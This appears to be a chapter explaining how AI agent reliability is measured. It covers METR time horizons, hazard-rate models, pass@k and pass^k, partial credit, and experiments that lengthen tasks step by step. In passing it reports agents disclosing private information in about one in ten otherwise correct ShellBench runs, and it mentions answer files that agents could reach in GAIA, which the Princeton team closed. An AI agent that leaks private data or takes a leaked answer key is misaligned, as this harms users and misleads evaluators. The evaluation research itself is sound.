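METR's curve summarises the results but doesn't explain why success falls with task length. In 2025, Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. The hazard rate is then constant, and success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, so each further stretch of that length halves the chance of success.

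Ord uses this to answer a puzzle about time horizons. If an agent can do a day's work, why can't it do two days' work by doing a day's work twice? An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has only a 25% chance of completing both. This is p^N again, with N counting stretches of human time instead of steps.

The model predicts the horizon at any success rate from a single number. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% reliability at a given task length roughly four years after reaching 50%. Ord found that the exponential curve fitted the 2025 data about as well as METR's, with one free parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that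 agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People did not fit the pattern. In METR's data they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. But he also noted that the human curve pools people of different ability, and such a mixture falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person's hazard is constant.

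### A hazard that falls with length

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, it gives

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If the shape parameter k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. The hazard falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. The agents' values cluster around 0.6, and the value for people is about 0.37. At 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the hazard by about a quarter.

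The consequences are easiest to see for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A falling hazard predicts more success on long tasks and less on short ones than a constant hazard does. Under a constant hazard, the 99% horizon of the one-hour agent is about 52 seconds, but with k at 0.6 it is about 3 seconds. For people, the formula gives about 0.04 seconds, which can't be right. So the Weibull curve is also unreliable far from the middle of the data.

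Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve. According to Ord, the two fit about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. But the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, which for the one-hour agent would be about a minute instead of 3 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he says the data can't settle the matter and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty matters more than the 50% horizon to a firm that needs 99 good reports out of 100.

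METR instead tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing results. The Weibull and METR's usual curve did similarly well, but a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. If steepness is the same for all models, so is the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, and the rise from 4 to 10 in the earlier table is mostly noise. Ord ran into the same problem with Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon. He expected its k to be lower than other agents', but found it was about the same and wrote that he was puzzled.

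### Do agents slip less late in a run?

METR's data don't show that an agent becomes safer the longer it has been working, although the title of Ord's second essay suggests this. The success rates at one hour and eight hours come from different sets of tasks, and the data don't track any run from its first hour to its eighth.

Differences between tasks, as in the earlier example of 20-step runs, can make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't fall in any run. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 52% of all one-hour tasks, 43% of two-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same half-life, an agent that succeeded on 52% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 27% of two-hour tasks and 7% of four-hour tasks. The agent's hazard is constant on each kind of task, but almost all of its successes at four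 hours come from the easier kind. Ord himself had raised this possibility in 2025.

One of METR's results suggests that such differences are large. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would come out the same way all six times. GPT-5's 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects which tasks it can do. A task that an agent fails every time may contain a step it does not know how to take, and no plausible slip rate would account for that failure.

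Another difficulty is that the horizontal axis measures human time, while slips happen at the agent's steps. METR says that agents take fewer actions than people, partly because they often write a whole program in one go and have to look up less. If doubling the human time multiplies the agent's steps by only 1.5, the number of steps grows roughly as the 0.6 power of human time. An agent with the same chance of a fatal slip at every step would then produce a Weibull curve with k of about 0.6. Its hazard per human minute would fall as tasks got longer, even though its hazard per step stayed constant.

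Longer tasks may also contain fewer difficult decisions per minute. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by METR's Ajeya Cotra, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons had suggested. For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, a constant hazard gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a job of four working weeks, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about 4%. These jobs were very well specified, though, and a few striking successes can't establish a success rate.

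Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives more systematic evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. He re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it does over most of the range, but that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an agent were tested only on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, each extra minute would seem to add hardly any risk of failure, and extrapolating from those results would be far too optimistic about longer tasks.

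Even if we knew how many steps each run took, we could not tell from a pass whether the agent made no slips or made several and repaired them. Agent B from the previous section could slip eight times as often as agent A and still have the same time horizon, if it repaired enough of its mistakes.

### How long does a task take a person?

All of these curves treat the human times as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual successful attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks rely most on researchers' estimates. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, only 5 have measured human times.

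Errors in these times make success appear to fall more gently with task length, as a falling hazard also would. If some tasks labelled as one hour really take four, the agent fails more "one-hour" tasks than it should, and if some labelled as eight hours really take two, it passes too many "eight-hour" tasks. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the times, watching how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes and raised its 80% horizon slightly, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between them shrank from 10 to 6, still twice the ratio expected under a constant hazard. METR warns against relying on these numbers, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

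*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) re-analysed how much the uncertainty matters to METR's main findings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%.

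The doubling time depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If everyone METR hired worked twice as slowly as a typical professional, every task would look twice as long and every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that changes with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the horizons of recent models would probably be too low compared with those of older ones.

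### What the tasks leave out

In *Against the METR graph*, the harshest criticism of the graph, Nathan Witkin calls the tasks contrived and argues that METR timed "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". Most of the people METR hired attended highly ranked universities, so he has a point about the sample. But the re-analysis suggests that a sample of unusually fast or slow workers would distort the task lengths on the graph much more than their rate of growth. Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer, because correcting the human times cannot make a self-contained programming exercise resemble ordinary office work.

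The original suite also had very few tasks at some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that it had only six between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have lengthened a model's horizon considerably by training it on such contests. METR made this harder by adding tasks in January 2026, but the effect of five RE-Bench tasks on Opus 4.6 shows that a narrow skill can still move the result by hours.

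METR lists many of these limits. Its tasks are well specified, have answers a program can check, and do not involve working with or competing against other agents. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable kinds of work. It also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same day as METR's November update, argues that extrapolations of the trend greatly overstate what agents do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some support for this, estimating that agents succeed on only 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

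METR notes that very few of its tasks are "punishing", so an agent can usually make a mistake without losing the whole task. A coding agent that breaks a program can run the tests, read the errors and try again, so a long horizon on such tasks may reflect skill at repairing mistakes as much as accurate work. The invoice agent could not try again once it had emailed its report or deleted the only copy of the receipts. Two agents with the same 12-hour horizon could have very different success rates on a task with several steps that can't be undone.

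## Repeated runs, partial credit and how rankings change

An agent that passes a task once may fail it on the next run, because language models choose their words partly at random and a different word early in a run can lead to a different plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst scores over its ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied with the randomness set to zero, because the computers that run the models introduce small differences. If a new agent gains two or three points in a single run, the gain may be luck.

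A tester who runs each task several times can report three different scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k. Pass^k (often "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed, so it falls as k grows.

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can let a model write five programs and keep whichever passes the tests. A customer service agent has only one attempt with each customer, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for agents in *τ-bench*. In their test, the agent works for an online shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the company's database ends in the only correct state. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

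The two notations are easy to confuse. Khanal and colleagues report this result as 25% "pass@8", which is impossible under the usual definition, because eight attempts are at least as likely as one to include a success.

To estimate pass^k for a task, Yao and colleagues take all possible groups of k runs and calculate the share that contain only successes. If an agent passes a task in 6 of 8 runs, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 36%. Cubing the observed success rate would give 42%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average. Pass@3 for the same task is 100%, because only two runs failed and any group of three must include a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a few runs can't show for certain what the agent will do in future. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of passing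 a task on each run has a 43% chance of passing all eight runs.

### Failures gather on particular tasks

The most detailed recent figures come from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip, based on more than 10 million requests from users of personal assistants. Each task comes with a messy folder of files, typically about 190, some out of date. The researchers tested 12 models in 5 harnesses at 3 levels of reasoning effort, with three runs of each task per setup, for a total of 53,100 runs.

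On average, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its runs. It passed at least one of three runs 75.1% of the time, and all three 48.8% of the time. The table compares these scores, and two from Bjarnason and colleagues, with the scores we would expect if every task were equally hard for the agent and its runs were independent.

| Agent | One run | At least one of k | If tasks were equally hard | All k | If tasks were equally hard |
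|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench (k = 3) | 62.5% | 75.1% | 95% | 48.8% | 24% |
| Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified (k = 5) | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |
| DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified (k = 5) | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Astra's three runs had the same result on 74% of tasks, compared with the 30% we would expect if all tasks were equally hard. We can also calculate from its three scores that another run succeeds about 86% of the time after one success on a task, but only about 23% of the time after a failure. Most of Astra's failures therefore come from tasks it fails repeatedly.

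This makes retrying less useful than the usual formula suggests. A user who lets Astra try three times gains about 13 points instead of the predicted 32, and only if the user can recognise the good result. Requiring repeated success also lowers the score less than the formula predicts. In *Bank-World* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's Opus attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times in one setting. It passed 6 tasks every time and 8 tasks never. Its pass^2 was 33%, its pass^4 was 27% and its pass^8 was 24%, which is the share of tasks it always passed. Requiring more successes in a row hardly lowers the score once those tasks are the only ones still contributing to it.

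An agent may fail some tasks every time because the tests are faulty. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as incorrect answer keys. Repeated runs can't reveal these errors, because they make every run fail in the same way.

Errors by a judge (a model that decides whether a run went right) can have the opposite effect and make a steady agent look erratic. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 models in the test, judged 90 of the 100 ShellBench tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria, they confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A run must meet every criterion to pass, so one wrong fail on a criterion fails the whole run. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged results repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. On some of the tasks where Astra's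 runs disagreed, the judge may therefore have been inconsistent rather than Astra.

### When two agents change places

Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 0.6 points on single runs, averaged over the five harnesses. In individual harnesses, the gap was much larger, and Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes scored higher.

| Harness | Astra, one run | Fable, one run | Astra, all three | Fable, all three |
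|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 44.0% |
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 52.7% | 48.3% |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 37.7% | 44.7% |

Fable led by 7.6 points in Anthropic's Claude Code, while Astra led by 4.7 in OpenAI's Codex. For a company that has already chosen its harness, the results in that harness are more useful than the average. Koc and colleagues can't say which part of a harness makes the difference, because each has its own instructions, tools and software. Across all the models they tested in every harness, the choice of model explained 96% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness less than 1%. But some of those models were very weak, and among the five best, the choice of harness explained 16.5%.

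Requiring success on all three runs can also change the ranking. Meta's Muse Wonder Full beat Claude Opus 5.5 on single runs, 47.4% to 47.0%, but Opus led on tasks solved all three times, 29.4% to 26.0%. Opus succeeded on fewer different tasks but repeated its successes more often. The single-run gap is too small to mean much, so it is safer to treat the two as equally good on one run and Opus as probably more consistent.

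Changing the marking can also reorder the harnesses. Many ShellBench criteria require the answer to name the files it relied on or to reject out-of-date information. When Koc and colleagues removed these two kinds of criteria, Codex rose from fourth place to first. However, the top four harnesses had been only 0.2 points apart, and Codex's new lead was 0.8 points. Among the 12 models, only two pairs of neighbours swapped places.

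Changing the scoring rule sometimes leaves the ranking the same but removes most of the leader's advantage. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) judged the same runs of web agents under two rules. With one of the judges, Claude's lead over Qwen was 8.33 points under one rule and 1.33 under the other. Claude still ranked first, but a buyer would have had much less reason to pay extra for it.

Scoring rules that give extreme weight to the worst results can reorder a whole ranking. SWE-fficiency, a test in which agents make programs run faster, combines task scores with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. An agent that scores 1 on 99 tasks and the minimum of 0.001 on the last gets 100/(99 + 1,000), or about 0.09, while an agent that scores 0.5 on every task gets 0.5. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*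 (2026) found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. Limiting how much any one task could lower the overall score changed the rank of six of the eight submissions and reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs.

Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard gives strict, isolated and core solve rates. Among the top nine agents listed, GPT-6 Astra has the best strict rate (16.3%), GPT-5.6 Sol the best isolated rate (32.1%) and Opus 5.5 the best core rate (74.0%). All the percentages are multiples of 1/196, so Sol's lead over Astra on the isolated rate appears to be a single item.

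Other rankings change less. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis in several stages, combined its component scores in 11 other ways. The same three agents stayed on top every time, and no agent moved more than two places. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives each run a graded score and counts it as a pass above 0.75. Moving that threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 reversed the order of about one in 20 pairs of agents in the pass^3 ranking, and moving it to 0.90 reversed about one in eight. Together with the ShellBench results, this suggests that large leads usually survive a change of scoring rule, unless the new rule lets a few tasks dominate, but leads of one or two points often don't.

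Koc and colleagues also counted how often an agent did the work correctly but broke a safety criterion, for example by disclosing private information. This happened in 2,589 of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, or about one in ten. The rate was 6.5% for Astra and 20.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An answer can also fail some of these criteria just by leaving something out, such as a plan for collecting a child from school, so the count overstates how often agents did something harmful.

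### Credit for part of the work

A pass-or-fail score gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and to one that missed only the last check. Partial credit separates them by splitting the task into parts. Khanal and colleagues define it as

partial credit = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed part i correctly and 0 if it didn't, and the weights w add up to 1. One of their tasks is to repair a program that queries its database far too often. Finding the cause earns 0.25, a fix that reduces the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20.

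The paper's choice of weights can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent finds the cause but changes nothing, leaving the data intact. It could score 0.45. Another agent reduces the queries but damages the data and fails the tests. It scores 0.35, or 0.60 if the marker also credits it with finding the cause. If finding the cause were worth only 0.10 and the fix 0.50, the first agent would drop to 0.30, and the second would score higher with or without credit for the cause.

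Khanal and colleagues split each task into only three to six parts, ordered from easiest to hardest, so an agent can earn a lot of credit for the easy beginning of a long task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long jobs in everyday computer programs, uses about 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, and checks them against the final state. More checkpoints reduce the influence of any single weight, but someone still has to choose them.

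Partial credit often makes an agent look much more capable. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that on OSWorld 2.0 its standard model completed 18.5% of tasks in full and earned 48.4% partial credit, while a larger version completed 21.2% and earned 53.3%. The larger model is ahead on both measures, but a reader who saw only the partial credit scores might think these agents finish half of the tasks, when they finish about a fifth.

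Khanal and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. On their longest tasks, partial credit and pass@1 rank the ten models in the same order, except that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, which are neighbours two points apart on both measures, swap places. So partial credit mainly changed the distances between models. Partial scores can also vary a lot between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, one model's partial score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs, although the software started each run in exactly the same state.

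### Rankings on short and long tasks

To show how agents decline as tasks get longer, Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of three fields and four lengths. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, tried each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the average partial credit in the simpler harness, grouped by how long the task would take a person.

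| Field | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Agents lost half of their partial credit in software engineering and almost none in document processing. Khanal and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person as long needs 15 to 25. An agent can convert a long file with a short program, whereas a person has to read it.

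The other harness gave the agent a notepad for recording what it had learned. The notepad didn't clearly help any of the ten models on the longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial credit from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues think writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space that the agents needed for the task.

Some models changed rank as the tasks got longer. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B passed about the same share of the shortest tasks, 74.7% and 75.8%, but Llama passed 54.5% of the longest and Qwen only 34.3%. The paper also reports that GLM-4.5 Air fell from first place to fourth, but this is less certain because its tables give different scores for short tasks. One gives GLM the best score, 94.9%, while another gives it 91% and puts MiniMax M2.5 first with 95%. The top four models were within a few points of each other on short tasks, so GLM's fall to 66.7% on the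 longest tasks is much better established than its first place on the short ones.

Khanal and colleagues call the order of models on the longest tasks the "reliability rank", but they base it on pass@1. It shows which models do well on long tasks, but does not directly measure which ones succeed every time.

Another of the paper's measures, the variance amplification factor, divides the variance of results on long tasks by the variance on short ones. The four best models had the highest values, about 2.4 to 2.6, and the paper calls high variance amplification a "capability signature". Most of this pattern follows from the pass rates. A pass-or-fail result with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. DeepSeek V3 passed 93.3% of the tasks in the two shorter groups and 83.2% in the two longer ones. Those rates alone give a ratio of about 2.2, and the paper reports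 2.49. The weakest model's pass rate fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, which gives 0.31, and the paper reports 0.26. The factor therefore adds little to the pass rates, and the paper's advice to prefer models with a high value seems mistaken.

### Does the meltdown measure detect meltdowns?

Khanal and colleagues also tried to find the point at which an agent stops working sensibly and starts going in circles or contradicting itself, which they call a meltdown. Their measure looks at the agent's last five tool calls and calculates their entropy, a measure of how mixed they are:

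H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. H is 0 if all five calls use the same tool and 2.32 bits if each uses a different one. A run counts as a meltdown at the first step where H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

With only five calls, H can take just seven values, and the lowest one above the threshold is 1.92, for two calls to one tool and one call each to three others. The measure therefore flags any agent that uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent working normally can meet this condition by listing a folder, reading two files, running a program and writing down the result. An agent that calls the same tool repeatedly, which is part of the paper's own definition of a meltdown, has an entropy of 0 and never triggers the measure. The harness stopped any run that repeated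 an identical call three times within six steps, but it recorded this separately from the entropy.

The measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but no more than 4% of any other model's. These two models also earned the most partial credit on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that strong models use more of their tools. Khanal and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, because they set the threshold from 1,590 short runs and left checking it against hand-labelled meltdowns for later work. Testing the explanations would require reading the flagged runs, or at least comparing how often flagged and unflagged runs of the same task succeed.

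### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from the success rate. They take four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and define twelve measures.

| Aspect | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The outcome, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the cost, over repeated runs of one task |
| Robustness | Success with and without tool faults, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
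| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often a run breaks a rule, and how severe the breaches are |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA. Each agent did every task five times. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over the two years, it improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. Agents coped well with tool faults but often did worse when the same instruction was reworded. They also tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order.

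The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the scales. In the current results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate succeeds on 80.0% and scores 0.85. The reliability scores differ much less than the success rates, but the lower reliability score is also much closer to its maximum than the lower success rate is. The more accurate agent's shortfall from the maximum is about three quarters smaller for accuracy and half smaller for reliability. This still supports the finding, but less strongly than the raw scores do.

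Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and an agent's overall score is the average over tasks. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 on it, the maximum, just like an agent that always passes. This is why the least accurate of the 15 agents ranks fifth in outcome consistency, at 0.80. The measure is useful for predicting what an agent will do next time, but it should never be used alone to judge quality.

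The first version of the formula used a variance estimate that was too large for pass-or-fail data, so any task with mixed results scored zero. The Princeton team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake, and a task with four successes in five runs now scores 0.36. The team also closed three ways for agents to find the GAIA answers, including a file in the agent's own folder that contained them. After both changes, the newest models were still more accurate than their predecessors but not much more reliable.

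The tracker's figures show why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average. The second-ranked agent broke a rule in 6% of its runs, with an average severity of just over 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the worst, which gives it a safety score of 0.97. If safety counted as a fourth part of the average, this agent's overall score would rise from 0.86 to about 0.89 despite these violations. The paper instead treats safety as a limit, so good results elsewhere can't offset any drop in it.

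### Missing essentials and near-successes

An average of parts can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose a marker splits the invoice task from the first section into five equal parts: opening the files, matching the payments, entering the credit notes, adding up the total and sending the report. The agent that entered the credit note as a debt completes four of them and earns 0.8, but the manager receives a total that is €800 too high. τ-bench avoids this by multiplying the scores for its two checks, so a run scores 1 only if the database is correct and the agent gave the customer all the necessary information, and 0 otherwise.

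The dinner task in ShellBench shows the effect of this strictness. A user asks for a restaurant for four people with different diets, budgets and journeys home, and wants to know exactly which files settled the cost and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs (98%), but only 152 runs (29%) passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the required files, and they received the same zero as the 9 runs that picked the wrong restaurant.

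The user did ask for the file names, so the marking isn't wrong, but a missing file name is easy to see and takes a minute to fix, while a wrong sign on a credit note looks like any other entry in the worksheet. One compromise is to name the essential parts in advance, score a run zero if any is missing, and give partial credit for the rest. The person who relies on the result would have to choose those parts, because a test designer doesn't know which mistakes that person would notice in time.

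## Experiments that lengthen a task step by step

Agents may fail METR's eight-hour tasks more often than its one-hour tasks because the decisions are harder, not because there are more of them. Researchers can separate these causes by inventing tasks whose steps are all about equally hard and changing only the number of steps. These tasks don't much resemble office work, but researchers can use them to see directly how slips accumulate.

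### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. Because the model was given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge it needed (the list), the test measured only whether it could carry out the plan.

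Sinha and colleagues count failures in two ways. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updates its total correctly at a given turn, even if the total it started from was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to that turn. A model that misreads one number at turn 3 and then adds correctly until turn 100 gets 99 of its 100 turns right, but the run fails and every total from turn 3 onwards is wrong.

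Sinha and colleagues start from p^N, the chance that a model with accuracy p on each step gets N steps in a row right. By this formula, a model has an even chance of completing about 70 steps at 99% accuracy and about 700 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show this improvement as less than one percentage point, although the model can now do tasks ten times as long. The paper's title refers to this illusion, in which scores on short tests can seem to stall while the length of task a model can handle keeps doubling.

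Sinha and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and the results were worse than a model with 99% accuracy on every turn would achieve. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, as would a model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

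The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they struggled to do both while keeping a total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models can keep a counter that rises by one at each step in settings where they fail at this running sum. The number of steps alone therefore does little to predict when a model will fail, even in a task this simple.

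### When the record contains mistakes

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, possibly because the record of earlier turns was growing or because mistakes in it led to more mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and controlled what share were wrong. If every earlier answer is correct, any loss of accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the record. Any further loss as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the mistakes.

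Both effects appeared. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, so size largely solved the problem of length. But they still did worse as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so a model may follow a series of wrong totals with another wrong total.

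Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why Qwen3-32B so often made a first mistake within 15 turns. It matters more for an agent that has to repair its own mistakes, because the record of those mistakes makes further ones more likely.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether all their earlier answers were wrong or none were. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training rewards success instead of likely text, and because the software removes earlier reasoning from the record, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking them to recheck their total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the extra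 text soon filled the space they had for the record.

Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This is possible because the latest total and the list contain everything the model needs, whereas an agent usually needs more than its recent turns. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that Sinha and colleagues changed only the history, in a test with no external environment. If a harness deleted step 8 from the invoice agent's history, the worksheet would still list the credit note as a debt, and the agent would have lost the best clue to what went wrong.

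Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest sum that reasoning models could complete in a single turn at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These 2025 models were much closer together on short tests. A model could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel instead of in sequence, so the researchers repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications and found a similar pattern.

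Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as "necessary, but not sufficient" for long real-world tasks. Each of their turns has one right answer, while an agent writing a report can follow several good plans, each with a different number of steps and different risks. Their task accuracy also counts a mistake as a failure even if the model later corrects it.

### Adding steps that nobody can skip

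Wang, Bai and colleagues, who defined the intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions a task needs, lengthen tasks that look more like an agent's work. Their test, HORIZON, extends a short task in one of two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that even a perfect agent would have to take. For example, instead of just making a log file writable, the agent must first make it read-only, check that this worked, and then make it writable. Breadth extension joins several short tasks into one. An agent in an online shop might have to summarise the reviews of a brush, then find the costs of the latest cancelled order and the latest pending one.

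| Field | Source of the tasks | Extension | Levels | Where success broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | WebArena | Breadth | 1–4 | Almost at once |
| Operating system | AgentBench | Depth | 1–8 | At later levels |
| Database | MAC-SQL | Depth | 1–8 | At later levels |
| Robot arms | A simulator | Breadth | 1–5 | Steeply from the start |

Wang, Bai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks. On the operating-system and database tasks, success stayed moderate until the later levels and then dropped sharply. On the web tasks, it dropped after very few added errands. Outside the robot tasks, the two models became harder to tell apart after the drop because both were failing nearly every task.

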